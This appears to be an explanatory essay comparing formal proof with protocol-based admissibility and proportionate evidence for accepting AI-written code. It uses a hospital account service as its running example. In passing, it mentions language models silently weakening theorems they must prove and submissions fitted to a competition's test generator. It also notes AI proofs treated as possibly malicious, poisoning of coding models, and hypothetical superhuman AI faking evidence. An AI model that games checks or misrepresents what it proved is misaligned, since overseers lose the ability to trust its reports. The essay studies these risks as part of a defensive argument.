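# Formal proof or proportionate evidence for AI-generated code

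## What it takes to trust code that an AI wrote

AI coding agents use large language models to write and change software from instructions in ordinary language. Before their code controls a pump or manages patient records, someone has to accept or refuse it. For decades, that decision rested mainly on a second programmer reading the change and asking questions before approving it, with tests and automatic checks as support. Mathematical proof can settle whether a program meets a precisely stated requirement, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that it protects only a narrow set of high-stakes components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

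*Protocol-Driven Development* (He and Yu, 2026), a proposal for governing generated software, gives the example of a small service that receives an identifier from a client. If no user account exists under that identifier, the service creates one; otherwise it returns the existing record. If an agent writes this service, the code may look right but still produce duplicate accounts. That mistake is a nuisance on a discussion forum, but in a hospital's register it can separate a patient from the record of an allergy.

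People's capacity to review code is now the main constraint. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Code volume at Salesforce rose less, by about 30%, but single changes there regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, according to *Scaling Code Reviews* (Appajodu and Boyapati). In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the 45% figure should be read with some caution.

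The share of agent-written code that is merged unread is harder to establish. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of agent-written pull requests (proposed changes that others can inspect before they join the main code) in popular repositories, though maintainers may look without leaving a trace. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. However, its results on independent review reverse depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Neither label fits a developer who typed the request and skimmed the result, because that person did not write the code but does not come to it fresh either.

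Some teams no longer try to read all of their code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) describes how agents search each proposed change to Anthropic's coding tool for bugs. A classifier then sets the number of human approvals required at zero, one or two, depending on the change's risk. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, although reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) still requires a person to own the decision to ship each change. That person needs another basis for the decision if they have not read the code.

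### Specification, verification and validation

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do, and the implementation is the code. Someone who wants a formal proof also needs a mathematical argument, checked by a machine, that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write verified programs, treats the specification, implementation and proof as separate parts of the task.

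Verification means checking that the code meets the specification, while validation means checking that the specification is the right one, which only people who know what the program is for can do. Suppose the hospital had wanted a repeated request to raise an alert, because such requests often mean that two patients have been confused. A service that returned the existing record without an alert would pass verification against the description above but fail validation.

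The description is also not yet a specification. He and Yu point out that it leaves open which fields a request must contain, how the service should recognise a duplicate, which errors it may return and what should happen on a retry. Two programmers could answer these questions differently and both claim to have followed the description.

The literature uses "validation" in different senses. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) calls tests, proofs and audits "validation techniques" because they all bear on whether code is acceptable for its purpose. The narrower sense is more useful here because a machine can do much of the work of verification but little of validation.

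### What each technique can show

Engineers have a range of techniques for checking a program, and they differ in what they deliver.

| Technique | How it works | What it produces | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one | A pass, or a concrete failure | That the program works on inputs nobody chose |
| Property-based testing | Checks a general rule on many generated inputs | An input that breaks the rule, or a number of inputs that did not | That the rule holds on every input |
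| Fuzzing | Feeds the program random or malformed input in search of a crash | Inputs that cause crashes | That no crash remains, or that answers are right |
| Static analysis | Examines the program's text without running it | Warnings or, from a sound analyser, a guarantee against one class of error | Whether every warning marks a real fault |
| Model checking | Explores the possible runs of a program, or of a model of it, often up to a fixed bound | A failing run, or confirmation that none exists within the bound | What happens beyond the bound, or where model and code differ |
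| Formal proof | Derives, in steps that a machine checks, that the program meets its specification | A guarantee for every input the specification covers | That the specification and the proof's assumptions are right |
| Runtime monitor | Compares the behaviour of the running program with a rule | A record of violations and sometimes a block on them | Anything that has not yet happened or that it cannot observe |

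An ordinary test of the account service might send one identifier twice and check that both replies describe the same account. A property-based test starts from the general rule that repeating a request must not create a second account, and software then generates the requests. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe libraries that try hundreds of random inputs in this way. They present fuzzing as a cruder, related method, useful because AI-written code that reads incoming data often assumes the input is well formed.

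All three methods run the program, so they leave most inputs untried. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports an audit of five entries in a competition to write fast code for QR factorisation, a standard matrix operation. The entries had passed all the competition's checks, but further tests exposed failures. Four of the five contained dedicated code for the kinds of matrix that the competition's own generator produced. A fixed set of tests is weak evidence when the author, human or machine, can fit the program to it.

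Static analysis avoids having to choose inputs by reasoning about ranges of values. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) gives the example of a program that takes a number from −10 to 10, doubles it if it is greater than 5, subtracts it from 9 otherwise, and then divides 20 by the result. The analyser calculates that the divisor always lies between 4 and 20, which rules out division by zero without running the program. However, an analyser that tracks ranges too coarsely raises false alarms, warning about errors that cannot occur.

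Model checking and deductive proof go further. A model checker could examine every sequence of, say, five requests to the account service and report any that ends with a duplicate, but its result would not cover a sixth request. *AutoSOUP* (2026) contrasts this bounded search, which runs automatically, with deductive proof, which can cover all executions but has demanded much expertise and manual effort. As *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) notes, even a checked proof establishes correctness only relative to the formal contract and its assumptions.

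A runtime monitor checks code as it runs, after the decision to accept it. It might detect a second record with the same identifier and block the request or undo the change. He and Yu limit such monitors to obligations visible in the running system and leave the rest to checks before release.

In practice, engineers combine these methods. Rinard supervised Anthropic's Claude Code as it wrote a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) and the proofs that the compiler was correct. Tests exposed the common faults quickly and with almost no human effort, and the proofs then removed the obscure ones.

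### Four meanings of "formally verified"

A claim that software is "formally verified" means little unless it says what the proof covers. At the weak end, the proof covers only the absence of crashes and similar errors. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that the phrase often means proof that certain bugs are absent, such as memory safety violations, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide to a programming language and toolset for proof, names its levels of assurance after metals, and silver means the absence of run-time errors. A program could reach silver and still do the wrong thing, such as an account service that opens a new account on every request.

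A stronger claim is that the code has certain selected properties. At the gold level, AdaCore asks for proof of key integrity properties, such as that critical data stay valid throughout a run and that the program changes state only in permitted ways. For the account service, the obvious property to prove is that no two records ever share an identifier. This would rule out the hospital's duplicates, but it would still allow a service that refuses every request, since such a service never creates a duplicate.

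Full functional correctness closes that gap. It corresponds to AdaCore's platinum level and requires a formal proof of everything the program must do. The proof would have to show that the account service gives the right reply, makes the right change to the stored records and returns the right error for every request and every possible state of those records. Somebody must first write all of those requirements down. *CNnotator* (2026), a tool that uses language models to annotate C programs for a verifier, handles only memory safety and leaves out functional correctness as "more subjective".

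The most ambitious reading is that the whole system behaves correctly in its environment, including the compiler, the database, the operating system and the hardware. Proofs of functional correctness do not establish this by themselves. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes HACL*, a cryptographic library whose developers proved its source code memory-safe and functionally correct. The project has still had several bugs in nine years of use.

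Rinard's compiler stored values in a processor register that macOS reserves. A test caught the fault, but a correctness proof could easily have missed it, because the formal model of the machine described the hardware, while the restriction comes from the operating system. Similarly, a proof about the account service's code cannot guarantee that the database keeps what the service writes to it.

How much people disagree about trusting AI-generated code depends on what is being claimed about it. They may disagree little about the absence of crashes, because someone who rejects a general demand for proof can still list memory safety among the things to prove, and He and Yu count theorem provers among the acceptable means of checking. People disagree far more about complete formal proof, because it presupposes that they can state everything they want in formal terms. *Abductive Vibe Coding*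 (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) describes a program that flags bank accounts for possible money laundering and must explain itself in language that is not accusatory. "Accusatory" has no standard definition that a prover could use. When the claim concerns the whole system, even a committed advocate of proof needs other evidence, if only to check that the real database and operating system match the proof's assumptions.

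### The two positions

Advocates of formal proof hold that when safety depends on AI-written code, the code should come with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) objects that AI is rewriting the world's software while nobody formally verifies the result. *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, by the research firm Galois, calls formal verification the gold standard and argues that AI could make it practical at industrial scale.

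The other position holds that it is enough to set conditions in advance that a program must meet to be admissible, and to require proportionate evidence, meaning stronger evidence when a failure could do more harm. He and Yu develop the idea of admissibility, while *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues for selective evidence instead of exhaustive inspection. Software architects in a focus group described in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) already take a similar approach. They accept AI proposals they do not fully understand when the possible damage is bounded, and verify thoroughly when it is not.

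## The case for requiring formal proof

Advocates of formal proof differ in how much they ask for, and few want a complete formal proof of all code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, mostly forecasts that AI will make proofs so much cheaper that ordinary software engineers will start to use them. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, but he does not say anyone must do so. He also accepts that, at least until recently, bugs in most systems have cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them.

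De Moura goes further and wants engineers to rebuild the foundations of modern software with proofs included: cryptography, core libraries, storage engines, compilers, and the code that reads incoming data. He created Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs and a machine checks them. He grants that most critical software works today, but doubts that engineers' usual methods can keep pace with AI.

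The programming-language designer Erik Meijer is more concerned with what AI agents do than with the products they build. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), he argues that an agent able to send emails or delete files should write its plan as a program and prove the plan safe before running any of it. In *Return of the Theorem* (2026), he treats a plan as unsafe until it is proved safe, because refusing a harmless plan does little harm when the agent can write another. This requirement covers every action, but each proof can be modest. One of his examples is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for one dollar. The dealer would write down its prices and a rule against selling below a floor price, and a solver would check that the plan allows only deals that follow the rules.

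*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, describes a complete chain from specification to running program. A language model writes the program together with a proof of its correctness, a proof assistant checks the proof, and a compiler that has itself been proved correct translates the program into machine code. The user then needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker. The essay presents this as a goal. Its author says models still get stuck and can silently weaken the statement they are meant to prove, so a person has to stay involved.

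The strictest demand comes from AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want hardware that cannot run a program unless the program carries a proof that it meets its specification. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI. They assume that some future AI systems will surpass the best human hackers and will be hostile or in hostile hands. But they also speak of "risk-commensurate specifications", so what has to be proved about a program would depend on the harm it could do. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, wants a person to write the specification, AI to write both the code and the proof, and a small program to check the proof.

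### How a proof is built and checked

To prove a program correct, a tool first combines its code and specification into verification conditions, which are purely logical statements. If all of them are true, the program meets its specification.

*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a library of verified computer science in Lean, gives the example of a program whose loop runs while a counter, starting at 0, is below a number n. The programmer states that n is not negative and supplies a loop invariant, a condition that should hold each time the loop repeats. The tool then produces four statements to prove. The first is that the invariant holds when the loop starts, the second is that each further pass preserves it, and the other two correspond to assertions the programmer wrote in the code. The two statements about the invariant cover every pass, even if the loop repeats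 a million times, so a short proof can cover an unlimited number of runs.

Next, a person or a machine has to find a proof of each statement. An automatic solver looks for a counterexample, a set of values that would make the statement false. If it can establish that there are none, the statement is true. In a proof assistant, a person or an AI system writes the proof as a script, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes using Claude Code in this way to prove one stage of a compiler correct. The author told the agent which part to attempt next and explained the reasoning in ordinary language when it got stuck, but wrote none of the proof's 7,800 lines.

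Finally, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the finished proof follows from the rules of logic. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof to a certificate in cryptography, which anyone can check efficiently no matter who produced it. Meijer compares it to a sudoku, which can take a long search to solve but is easy to check once completed.

Advocates disagree about which tools to use. Meijer prefers automatic solvers because he thinks Lean requires too much mathematical sophistication. De Moura objects that a bare pass or fail gives an AI nothing to learn from, and that proofs which rely on solvers often break when the solver changes. The choice also affects what users have to trust. Solvers are large, complicated programs, and a user who cannot check a solver's reasoning separately has to trust that its result is correct.

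### A proof about the account service

The account service is simple enough to prove correct by hand. Let s stand for the stored records and x for the identifier in a request. The service is then a function f that takes x and s and gives back a reply y and the records as they stand afterwards, s'. It works as follows:

- It looks up x in s. If it finds a record, it replies with that record and leaves the records unchanged.
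- If it finds nothing, it creates a record r, inserts it under x and replies with r.

A repeated request should get the same reply and change nothing. In symbols:

**If f(x, s) = (y, s'), then f(x, s') = (y, s').**

The proof has two cases, one for each branch of the code.

*The service found a record.* It left the records unchanged, so s' is the same as s. Repeating the request therefore computes f(x, s) again and gives the same result, (y, s').

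*The service inserted a record.* The reply y is the new record r, and s' is s with r added under x. When the request comes again, the service finds r under x in s', so it takes the branch for an existing record, replies with r and leaves s' unchanged. The result is (r, s'), which is (y, s').

These few lines cover every identifier and every possible set of records, but they rest on two assumptions. The first is that a lookup after an insert returns the inserted record. This depends on the database, and it can fail if the service writes to one copy of the data and reads from another that has not yet been updated. The second is that requests run one at a time. If two requests for the same patient arrive together, both may look up the identifier, find nothing and insert a record. The hospital then has a duplicate, and f no longer describes what the service does.

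Writing the theorem down also exposes choices that the plain-language description left open. Suppose the service replied "account created" to the original request and "account found" to the repeat. Many programmers would consider that good design, but the theorem would be false because the two replies differ. The theorem also covers only an immediate repeat. If requests for other patients come in between, the proof needs a further step showing that an insert under one identifier doesn't change the records under any other. De Moura counts this as a benefit of proof, because tests can be based on the programmer's wrong assumptions, whereas a proof attempt gets stuck until somebody states or corrects them.

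### Making the producer supply the proof

The idea that untrusted code should come with a proof is older than language models. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to programs that run inside the core of an operating system, where they may run faster but can also do the most damage. The operating system published a safety policy, and each program had to carry a proof that it obeyed the policy. Necula and Lee tried this with packet filters, small programs that select network traffic. Each proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without any safety checks to slow it down.

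Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the method in detail. The consumer, who will run the code, writes a policy specifying which operations the code may perform and under what conditions. The producer and the consumer each compute the verification condition. The producer proves it, and the consumer uses it to check that the attached proof proves the right statement. If somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. Necula contrasts this with digital signatures, which show only who produced the code, when even trusted people make mistakes.

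Proof-carrying code suits AI-written software because nobody has to judge the producer. Denney and Fischer had already applied this reasoning to two conventional code generators, programs that turn a high-level description into source code, in *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification* (2006). The traditional way to certify such code was to verify the generator as thoroughly as the code it produced, which they considered infeasible for any realistic generator. Instead, they had the generators add annotations, such as loop invariants, to the code. A separate component, simple enough to check by reading, turned the annotated code into proof obligations, which automatic theorem provers then tried to prove.

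The provers were too complicated to verify, and some similar provers had accepted false statements. Denney and Fischer therefore had another prover check the proofs step by step. In a trial with 109 obligations, one prover solved 83, and all 83 proofs passed the checks they ran. A second prover solved 48, of which 46 passed. The other two failed because the checking prover could not confirm a step in converting the problem; no one found an error.

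They proved particular safety properties, such as that the program gives every variable a value before using it, and did not attempt to prove full correctness. They also generated explanations in English, because certification is a social process as well as a technical one and a raw proof does little to help an inspector understand why the code is safe. Their reasoning about trust applies to language models too, since it never depended on how the generator worked. Their results apply only partly, because simple annotations were enough for the very regular code the old generators wrote, and an AI agent's code is not regular in that way.

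### Why a proof is worth more than other evidence

A proof covers every input that meets its stated conditions. De Moura's main example is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that Claude translated into Lean. The theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level, provided the data are smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte). The size limit shows why such a theorem needs close reading. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that later testing found two bugs in places the proofs did not cover.

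Proof can also cover properties that ordinary tests do not measure. De Moura imagines an AI rewriting a TLS library, the software that encrypts web traffic. The new code always gives the right answer, but one of its branches depends on the secret key, so an attacker who can time the code precisely learns something about the key. A test that only compares outputs would miss this, but an attempt to prove that no branch depends on the key would fail at that line.

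Another argument is that a small proof checker can be trusted no matter who or what wrote the proof. De Moura estimates that a suitable checker, or kernel, needs a few thousand lines of code, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for another proof system. People can study programs of that size thoroughly and write several independent versions. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to establish its stated conclusion. It includes the kernel but not the AI that found the proof. De Moura adds that the checker should not come from the company that supplies the AI, because that company would have a conflict of interest.

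The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. It recommends that a trusted person write the theorem in a separate file. A tool then confirms that the AI has proved exactly this theorem without adding extra axioms (statements assumed without proof), and several independently written kernels check the result. This procedure guards against models that silently weaken a theorem, as long as the person wrote the right one.

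Kernels can still contain errors. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian reports that in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Kleppmann's view that it is "virtually impossible" to sneak a false proof past a checker was therefore too confident, at least for a single kernel. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean now has two verified checkers, with a third on the way. An error in one kernel matters much less if a false proof also has to get past other checkers.

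Security strengthens the case for proof because attackers look for the rare inputs that break a program, even if ordinary users may never encounter them. De Moura points out that an attacker can also study a test suite and plant faults that it will not catch, for instance by poisoning a coding model's training data. Barrett and colleagues add that AI makes it much easier to find weaknesses in existing code. In one encouraging but limited example they cite, a drone running seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, withstood six weeks of attacks by one expert team.

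Tegmark and Omohundro support the point about attackers with Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if a statement is true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. They apply the theorem to computers, which have a finite number of states. If no proof exists that a computer is safe, they reason, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable enough adversary may find it.

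This is right for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but a machine may be provably safe even though nobody has found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this. They reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, and that an intelligent adversary can fake evidence but cannot prove something false. That is a serious reason to demand proofs when the adversary may be a superhuman AI with control over the evidence. It has less force for the hospital's account service, where the most likely danger is a mistake that nobody is trying to hide.

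Proof also reduces what people have to read. De Moura recalls Heartbleed, a flaw that a single person introduced into the encryption library OpenSSL and that two years of code review missed. Kleppmann hopes people will stop looking at AI-written code altogether and read the specification instead, just as programmers rarely look at the machine code their compilers produce. This saves effort only if the specification is easier to understand than the code, as it is for the account service, whose specification is one line.

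For more complicated software, de Moura suggests writing a slow, simple program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification. An AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same results. Kleppmann admits that writing and reading specifications will still take expertise, and he expects this to become the hard part of the work.

Meijer also argues that the precision of formal proof makes up for the unreliability of language models. A model may write nonsense nine times out of ten without doing any harm, because the checker rejects the nonsense and the model tries again. He therefore considers generated code disposable, since a plan that fails the check can be thrown away and replaced with a new one.

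One of Meijer's own examples shows how much depends on the specification. A user asks an agent to delete two text files, and the specification requires only that those two files be gone afterwards. An agent that deletes every text file satisfies it. Meijer therefore adds a frame condition, which requires everything the user did not mention to stay as it was. The plan to delete all text files then fails the check. An exact specification can compensate for an erratic generator, but the generator can still do damage wherever the specification has a gap.

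De Moura's last argument is that when components are proved against a shared specification, their proofs can be combined. Two components that each pass their own tests may still fail together, because each relies on something the other does not provide. Suppose the hospital's database came with a proof that a lookup after an insert returns the inserted record. The account service's proof would no longer have to assume this. The benefit grows as more of the surrounding software is verified, which helps to explain why de Moura wants to start with the components that everything else uses.

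### How strict the requirement should be

Taken strictly, these arguments imply that if a failure could endanger people, nobody should run AI-written code until a machine has checked a proof that it meets its specification, however many tests it has passed. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this rule into hardware, and Meijer would apply it to every action an agent takes.

The rule assumes, as Meijer states most clearly, that refusing a safe action does much less harm than allowing an unsafe one. This is plausible for the controls of a nuclear weapon. It is less obvious for a hospital waiting for better software, because patients may also come to harm while engineers look for a proof. Meijer answers that the agent can always write another plan, but this works only if the agent can find a proof for some acceptable plan.

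Many advocates would settle for less. De Moura calls testing and proof complementary. Meijer accepts checks on the running program where proof in advance is difficult, and notes that Java already verifies much of a program before running it but checks each array position when it is used. Denney and Fischer were content to prove selected safety properties. On this weaker view, engineers should prove the properties that matter most for safety wherever they can state them exactly, and rely on other evidence for the rest. For the account service, they would prove that a repeated request never creates a second record, then test whether the real database returns what it has just stored and whether the service handles requests one at a time.

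## The case for defining what may be admitted and asking for evidence

Instead of requiring proof for everything, people can write down what every acceptable program must satisfy and then make it the central step to decide what kind of evidence is enough for each property. An engineer who proves one property of the account service and tests the others has made this kind of decision.

The idea is older than AI-written code. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argued that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a claim of dependability is useful only if it is explicit.

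Protocol-Driven Development, by He and Yu, applies this thinking to generated software. When an AI system can write a new version of a program quickly and cheaply, a team has little reason to preserve the old code. Instead, it needs to keep a statement of the requirements any version must meet, which the paper calls a protocol.

The protocol replaces the usual prose description. He and Yu use the term "natural language tax" for the work that relying on prose creates. Engineers and AI agents have to guess at what the text leaves out, repair the results when their guesses conflict, and revise the text as the code changes. Example tests are more exact, but they seldom limit what a program may do besides giving the right answers, such as which servers it contacts.

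### What a protocol contains

A protocol consists of three sets of invariants, conditions that must hold in every permitted run of a program:

**P = (S, B, O)**

The structural invariants, S, fix the form of the program's inputs and outputs, namely the fields of a request, the type of each field and the errors the program may return. The behavioural invariants, B, are general rules about what the program does, for instance that the same input always gives the same output. The operational invariants, O, limit what the program may use and access, including time, memory, files, outside servers and other people's code.

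A program is admissible if it satisfies all three. Let I_S, I_B and I_O be the sets of programs that satisfy S, B and O. The admissible programs are the ones that belong to every set:

**I_P = I_S ∩ I_B ∩ I_O**

To define "satisfies", He and Yu start from what somebody outside the program could observe, such as its replies, its errors, the calls it makes and the resources it uses. The protocol determines which observations are relevant. Let Obs(I) be all the relevant observations of a program I, and let Φ(ω) mean that the observation ω is acceptable. Then I satisfies P exactly when:

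**Φ(ω) is true for every ω in Obs(I).**

How the program works inside doesn't matter, so a Python service and a Rust service can both satisfy the same protocol. But the word "every" makes the definition strict. A service that gives a wrong reply to one valid request in a billion does not satisfy its protocol, even if all the tests miss that request. He and Yu's target is as demanding as a theorem about the same conditions, but unlike the advocates of proof, they leave open how to show that a program has met it.

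### The account service as a protocol

The account service is one of He and Yu's own examples. Its protocol contains rules of each kind:

- Structural: one schema (a machine-readable description of a data format) defines the required and optional fields of a request, and another defines the reply, including a fixed list of errors.
- Behavioural: if f(x, s) = (y, s'), then f(x, s') = (y, s'). In addition, errors are deterministic, and no two records share an identifier.
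- Operational: the service writes to the database at most once per request, has no outbound network access and replies within a set time.

The formula is the theorem that the earlier proof established about repeated requests. The operational rules cover matters outside that theorem. For example, a service could handle every repeated request correctly and still send each patient's identifier to an advertising company. The ban on network access would prevent this, but it needs an exception if the hospital's database runs on another machine. The fraud-scoring service in He and Yu's protocol has such an exception, which lets it connect only to one named internal server.

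The protocol does not prescribe how the generator writes the service. The service may look up the identifier before inserting a record, or insert straight away and let the database reject duplicates. Simultaneous requests can still create duplicates when the service looks up first, so the rule on unique identifiers admits that design only if something else prevents them, such as a uniqueness constraint in the database.

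The rules listed above would also let through a service that refuses every request, provided the schema allows an error such as "temporarily unavailable". A proof that no two records share an identifier has the same gap. Somebody has to add a rule that a valid request with an unused identifier must produce a new record.

A rule can be too strict as well. If the hospital must also store an audit entry in the same database whenever it registers a patient, a limit of one write may exclude every useful program.

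### How a program gets in

He and Yu divide the work among people or systems that write protocols, generators that write code, and validators. A validator is the tool or set of tools that decides whether a candidate program satisfies the protocol, and the generator takes no part in that decision.

Before any code exists, the protocol's author checks it against the protocols of the surrounding components, since a sign-up page that sends a field the account service doesn't accept would cause problems even if each part worked on its own. The author then seals the rules in a numbered version, along with a list of approved validators and their versions. A generator may not weaken or reinterpret the rules, and any change to them requires a new version and a new round of checks between components.

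The generator then proposes programs, using any model, prompt or programming language. The validator treats each candidate as untrusted. It checks the data formats against S, tests or otherwise analyses the behaviour against B, and runs the program in a restricted environment to see whether it stays within O. All three checks are necessary because a program can pass one and fail another, for example by giving correct replies while writing hidden temporary files.

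If the candidate passes, the validator issues a signed evidence record:

**E = H(P, I, V, R, t)**

Here P is the sealed protocol, I the program, V the validators and their versions, R the results, and t the time and circumstances. H is a cryptographic digest or signature that ties them together, so nobody can pass the record off as approval of a different program. The team also keeps a log of what the validator found, including software packages, resource use and any behaviour that the protocol did not require. The team can make useful behaviour a rule in a later version of the protocol.

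He and Yu sketch such a record for their fraud-scoring service. A property checker generated 5,000 cases and found no counterexample. The service's 95th-percentile response time was 61 milliseconds, against a limit of 75, and it made no forbidden network connections and wrote no files. The recorded decision was to admit the service. The figures are invented to show the format, but a real record like this would give an auditor specific results from named tools instead of an assurance that the tests passed.

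Evidence collection continues after release. A monitor outside the program compares its behaviour with the rules that can be checked from live data, and adds a signed block to a ledger at regular intervals. Each block includes a digest of the previous one, which makes it hard to alter the history unnoticed. In He and Yu's example, the fraud-scoring service is allowed to request customer data only once per transaction, but a change in traffic causes it to make two requests. The monitor records the violation and blocks the affected route. A generator then receives the details and proposes a repair, which goes through the same full validation as any other candidate.

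### What the theorems establish

A sound validator never accepts a program that violates the protocol. He and Yu prove that if the validator is sound and the evidence record is securely tied to the program and the protocol, every program it accepts is admissible. The proof takes a few lines because soundness already implies most of the conclusion. They call the theorem "intentionally conditional", and the condition is difficult to meet in practice. The 5,000 successful cases in the sample record do not by themselves make the property checker sound, since the next case might have failed.

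Applying formal proof to the validator is one way to strengthen the condition. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, lists formal proof as one way to strengthen confidence in a verifier where feasible, but does not require it for every piece of work. A single proof about a validator could support many decisions about programs, though it would not help if the protocol contained the wrong rules.

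He and Yu's other main theorem is that if two programs satisfy the same protocol, a team can exchange one for the other without breaking any component that relies only on what the protocol guarantees. This makes it reasonable to throw code away. A team could move the account service to another programming language, or regenerate it after someone finds a vulnerability in a package it uses, without renegotiating with every other team.

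This theorem is conditional too. Suppose a hospital's billing system assumes that account numbers rise in order of registration. The old account service numbered accounts that way, but its replacement assigns random numbers. If the protocol doesn't mention the order, both services are admissible, and billing fails after the switch. He and Yu would say that the billing system relied on an accident and that the replacement exposed the mistake. They are right by their definitions, but those definitions don't prevent the billing failure.

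The hospital could add a rule on numbering. An extra rule can only shrink the admissible set, as He and Yu show, so a stricter protocol preserves every earlier guarantee. It may also exclude the program now running, which the hospital would then have to replace.

### What He and Yu concede

He and Yu accept that a badly written protocol may miss what people intended, and that an unsound validator may admit programs that break the rules. Monitors can slow a system down, raise false alarms, miss violations or conflict with privacy. A ledger can also mislead if the monitor samples too little traffic or hides too much data. They summarize the approach as moving the difficulty from writing code to writing good protocols and building reliable validators and monitors.

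They also concede that some properties take a lot of resources to check or are even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. Whether a program will eventually finish is the classic example. For such properties, a sound validator that always gives an answer must reject some admissible programs. That may be tolerable when a generator can easily write another version, and Meijer makes the same argument in defending the strict demand for proof. It is a greater problem if the validator rejects every useful version.

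The approach is also untested, so its main support so far is its reasoning. He and Yu's examples are worked illustrations, and the May 2026 versions of the proposal contain an agenda for experiments but no results. They suggest generating many programs for the same task from a prose description, from a description with tests and from a protocol, then measuring how much the programs differ. They would also plant violations, such as unauthorised network access or hidden file writes, and count how many the validator stops. They say the case for protocols would be weaker if about as many violations got through as in an ordinary test-based process.

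### Matching the evidence to the risk

The choice of validators is where a team can match the evidence to the risk. Each protocol comes with a list of the validators it requires, and He and Yu allow anything from property-based tests to model checkers and theorem provers. A discussion forum and a hospital could therefore use nearly the same rules for their account services and ask for very different evidence. One possible division is as follows:

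| Rule | Evidence for a forum | Evidence for a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and replies match the schemas | Automatic check on generated requests | The same check, plus a test of every listed error |
| A repeated request changes nothing | Property-based test | Formal proof about the code, plus tests with the real database |
| No two records share an identifier | Test with simultaneous requests | Model checking of simultaneous requests and a uniqueness constraint in the database |
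| No outbound network access | Trial run in a restricted environment | A permanent block by the operating system |
| Replies arrive within the time limit | Measurement before release | Measurement under peak load and a monitor afterwards |

Under He and Yu's proposal, the hospital does not have to choose the right-hand column. It could admit a program after 5,000 random tests and still be following their process correctly, because they state no rule that ties the strength of evidence to the possible harm. They come closest when they say that a protocol may not be worth writing for small, short-lived or low-risk software, that the validators themselves may need extra safeguards in high-assurance settings, and that the cost of validation should be proportionate to its benefits.

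*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that uses a score for the possible consequences of a change to select the required checks, but the system governs changes that AI agents make to live infrastructure, not the admission of code.

Other proposals make risk part of the decision to admit. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), which covers the automated steps that prepare data and build AI models, the risk tier helps determine which checks are mandatory. Teams must support the classification with evidence, so they cannot avoid the harder checks by declaring their own work harmless. This precaution is sensible because the people who want to release a program often know the most about it and have the most to gain from a low rating. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) puts the risk level in the record of each decision, along with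 any unfinished obligations and how independent the verifier was. If nobody knows everything a change might affect, higher-risk work needs wider re-checking.

### Attaching evidence to each guarantee

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) links evidence to risk more directly, through a Verification Contract. The contract, unlike a specification, lists what somebody must demonstrate before release. For each requirement, it gives guarantees that a test or analysis could disprove, and the evidence each one needs.

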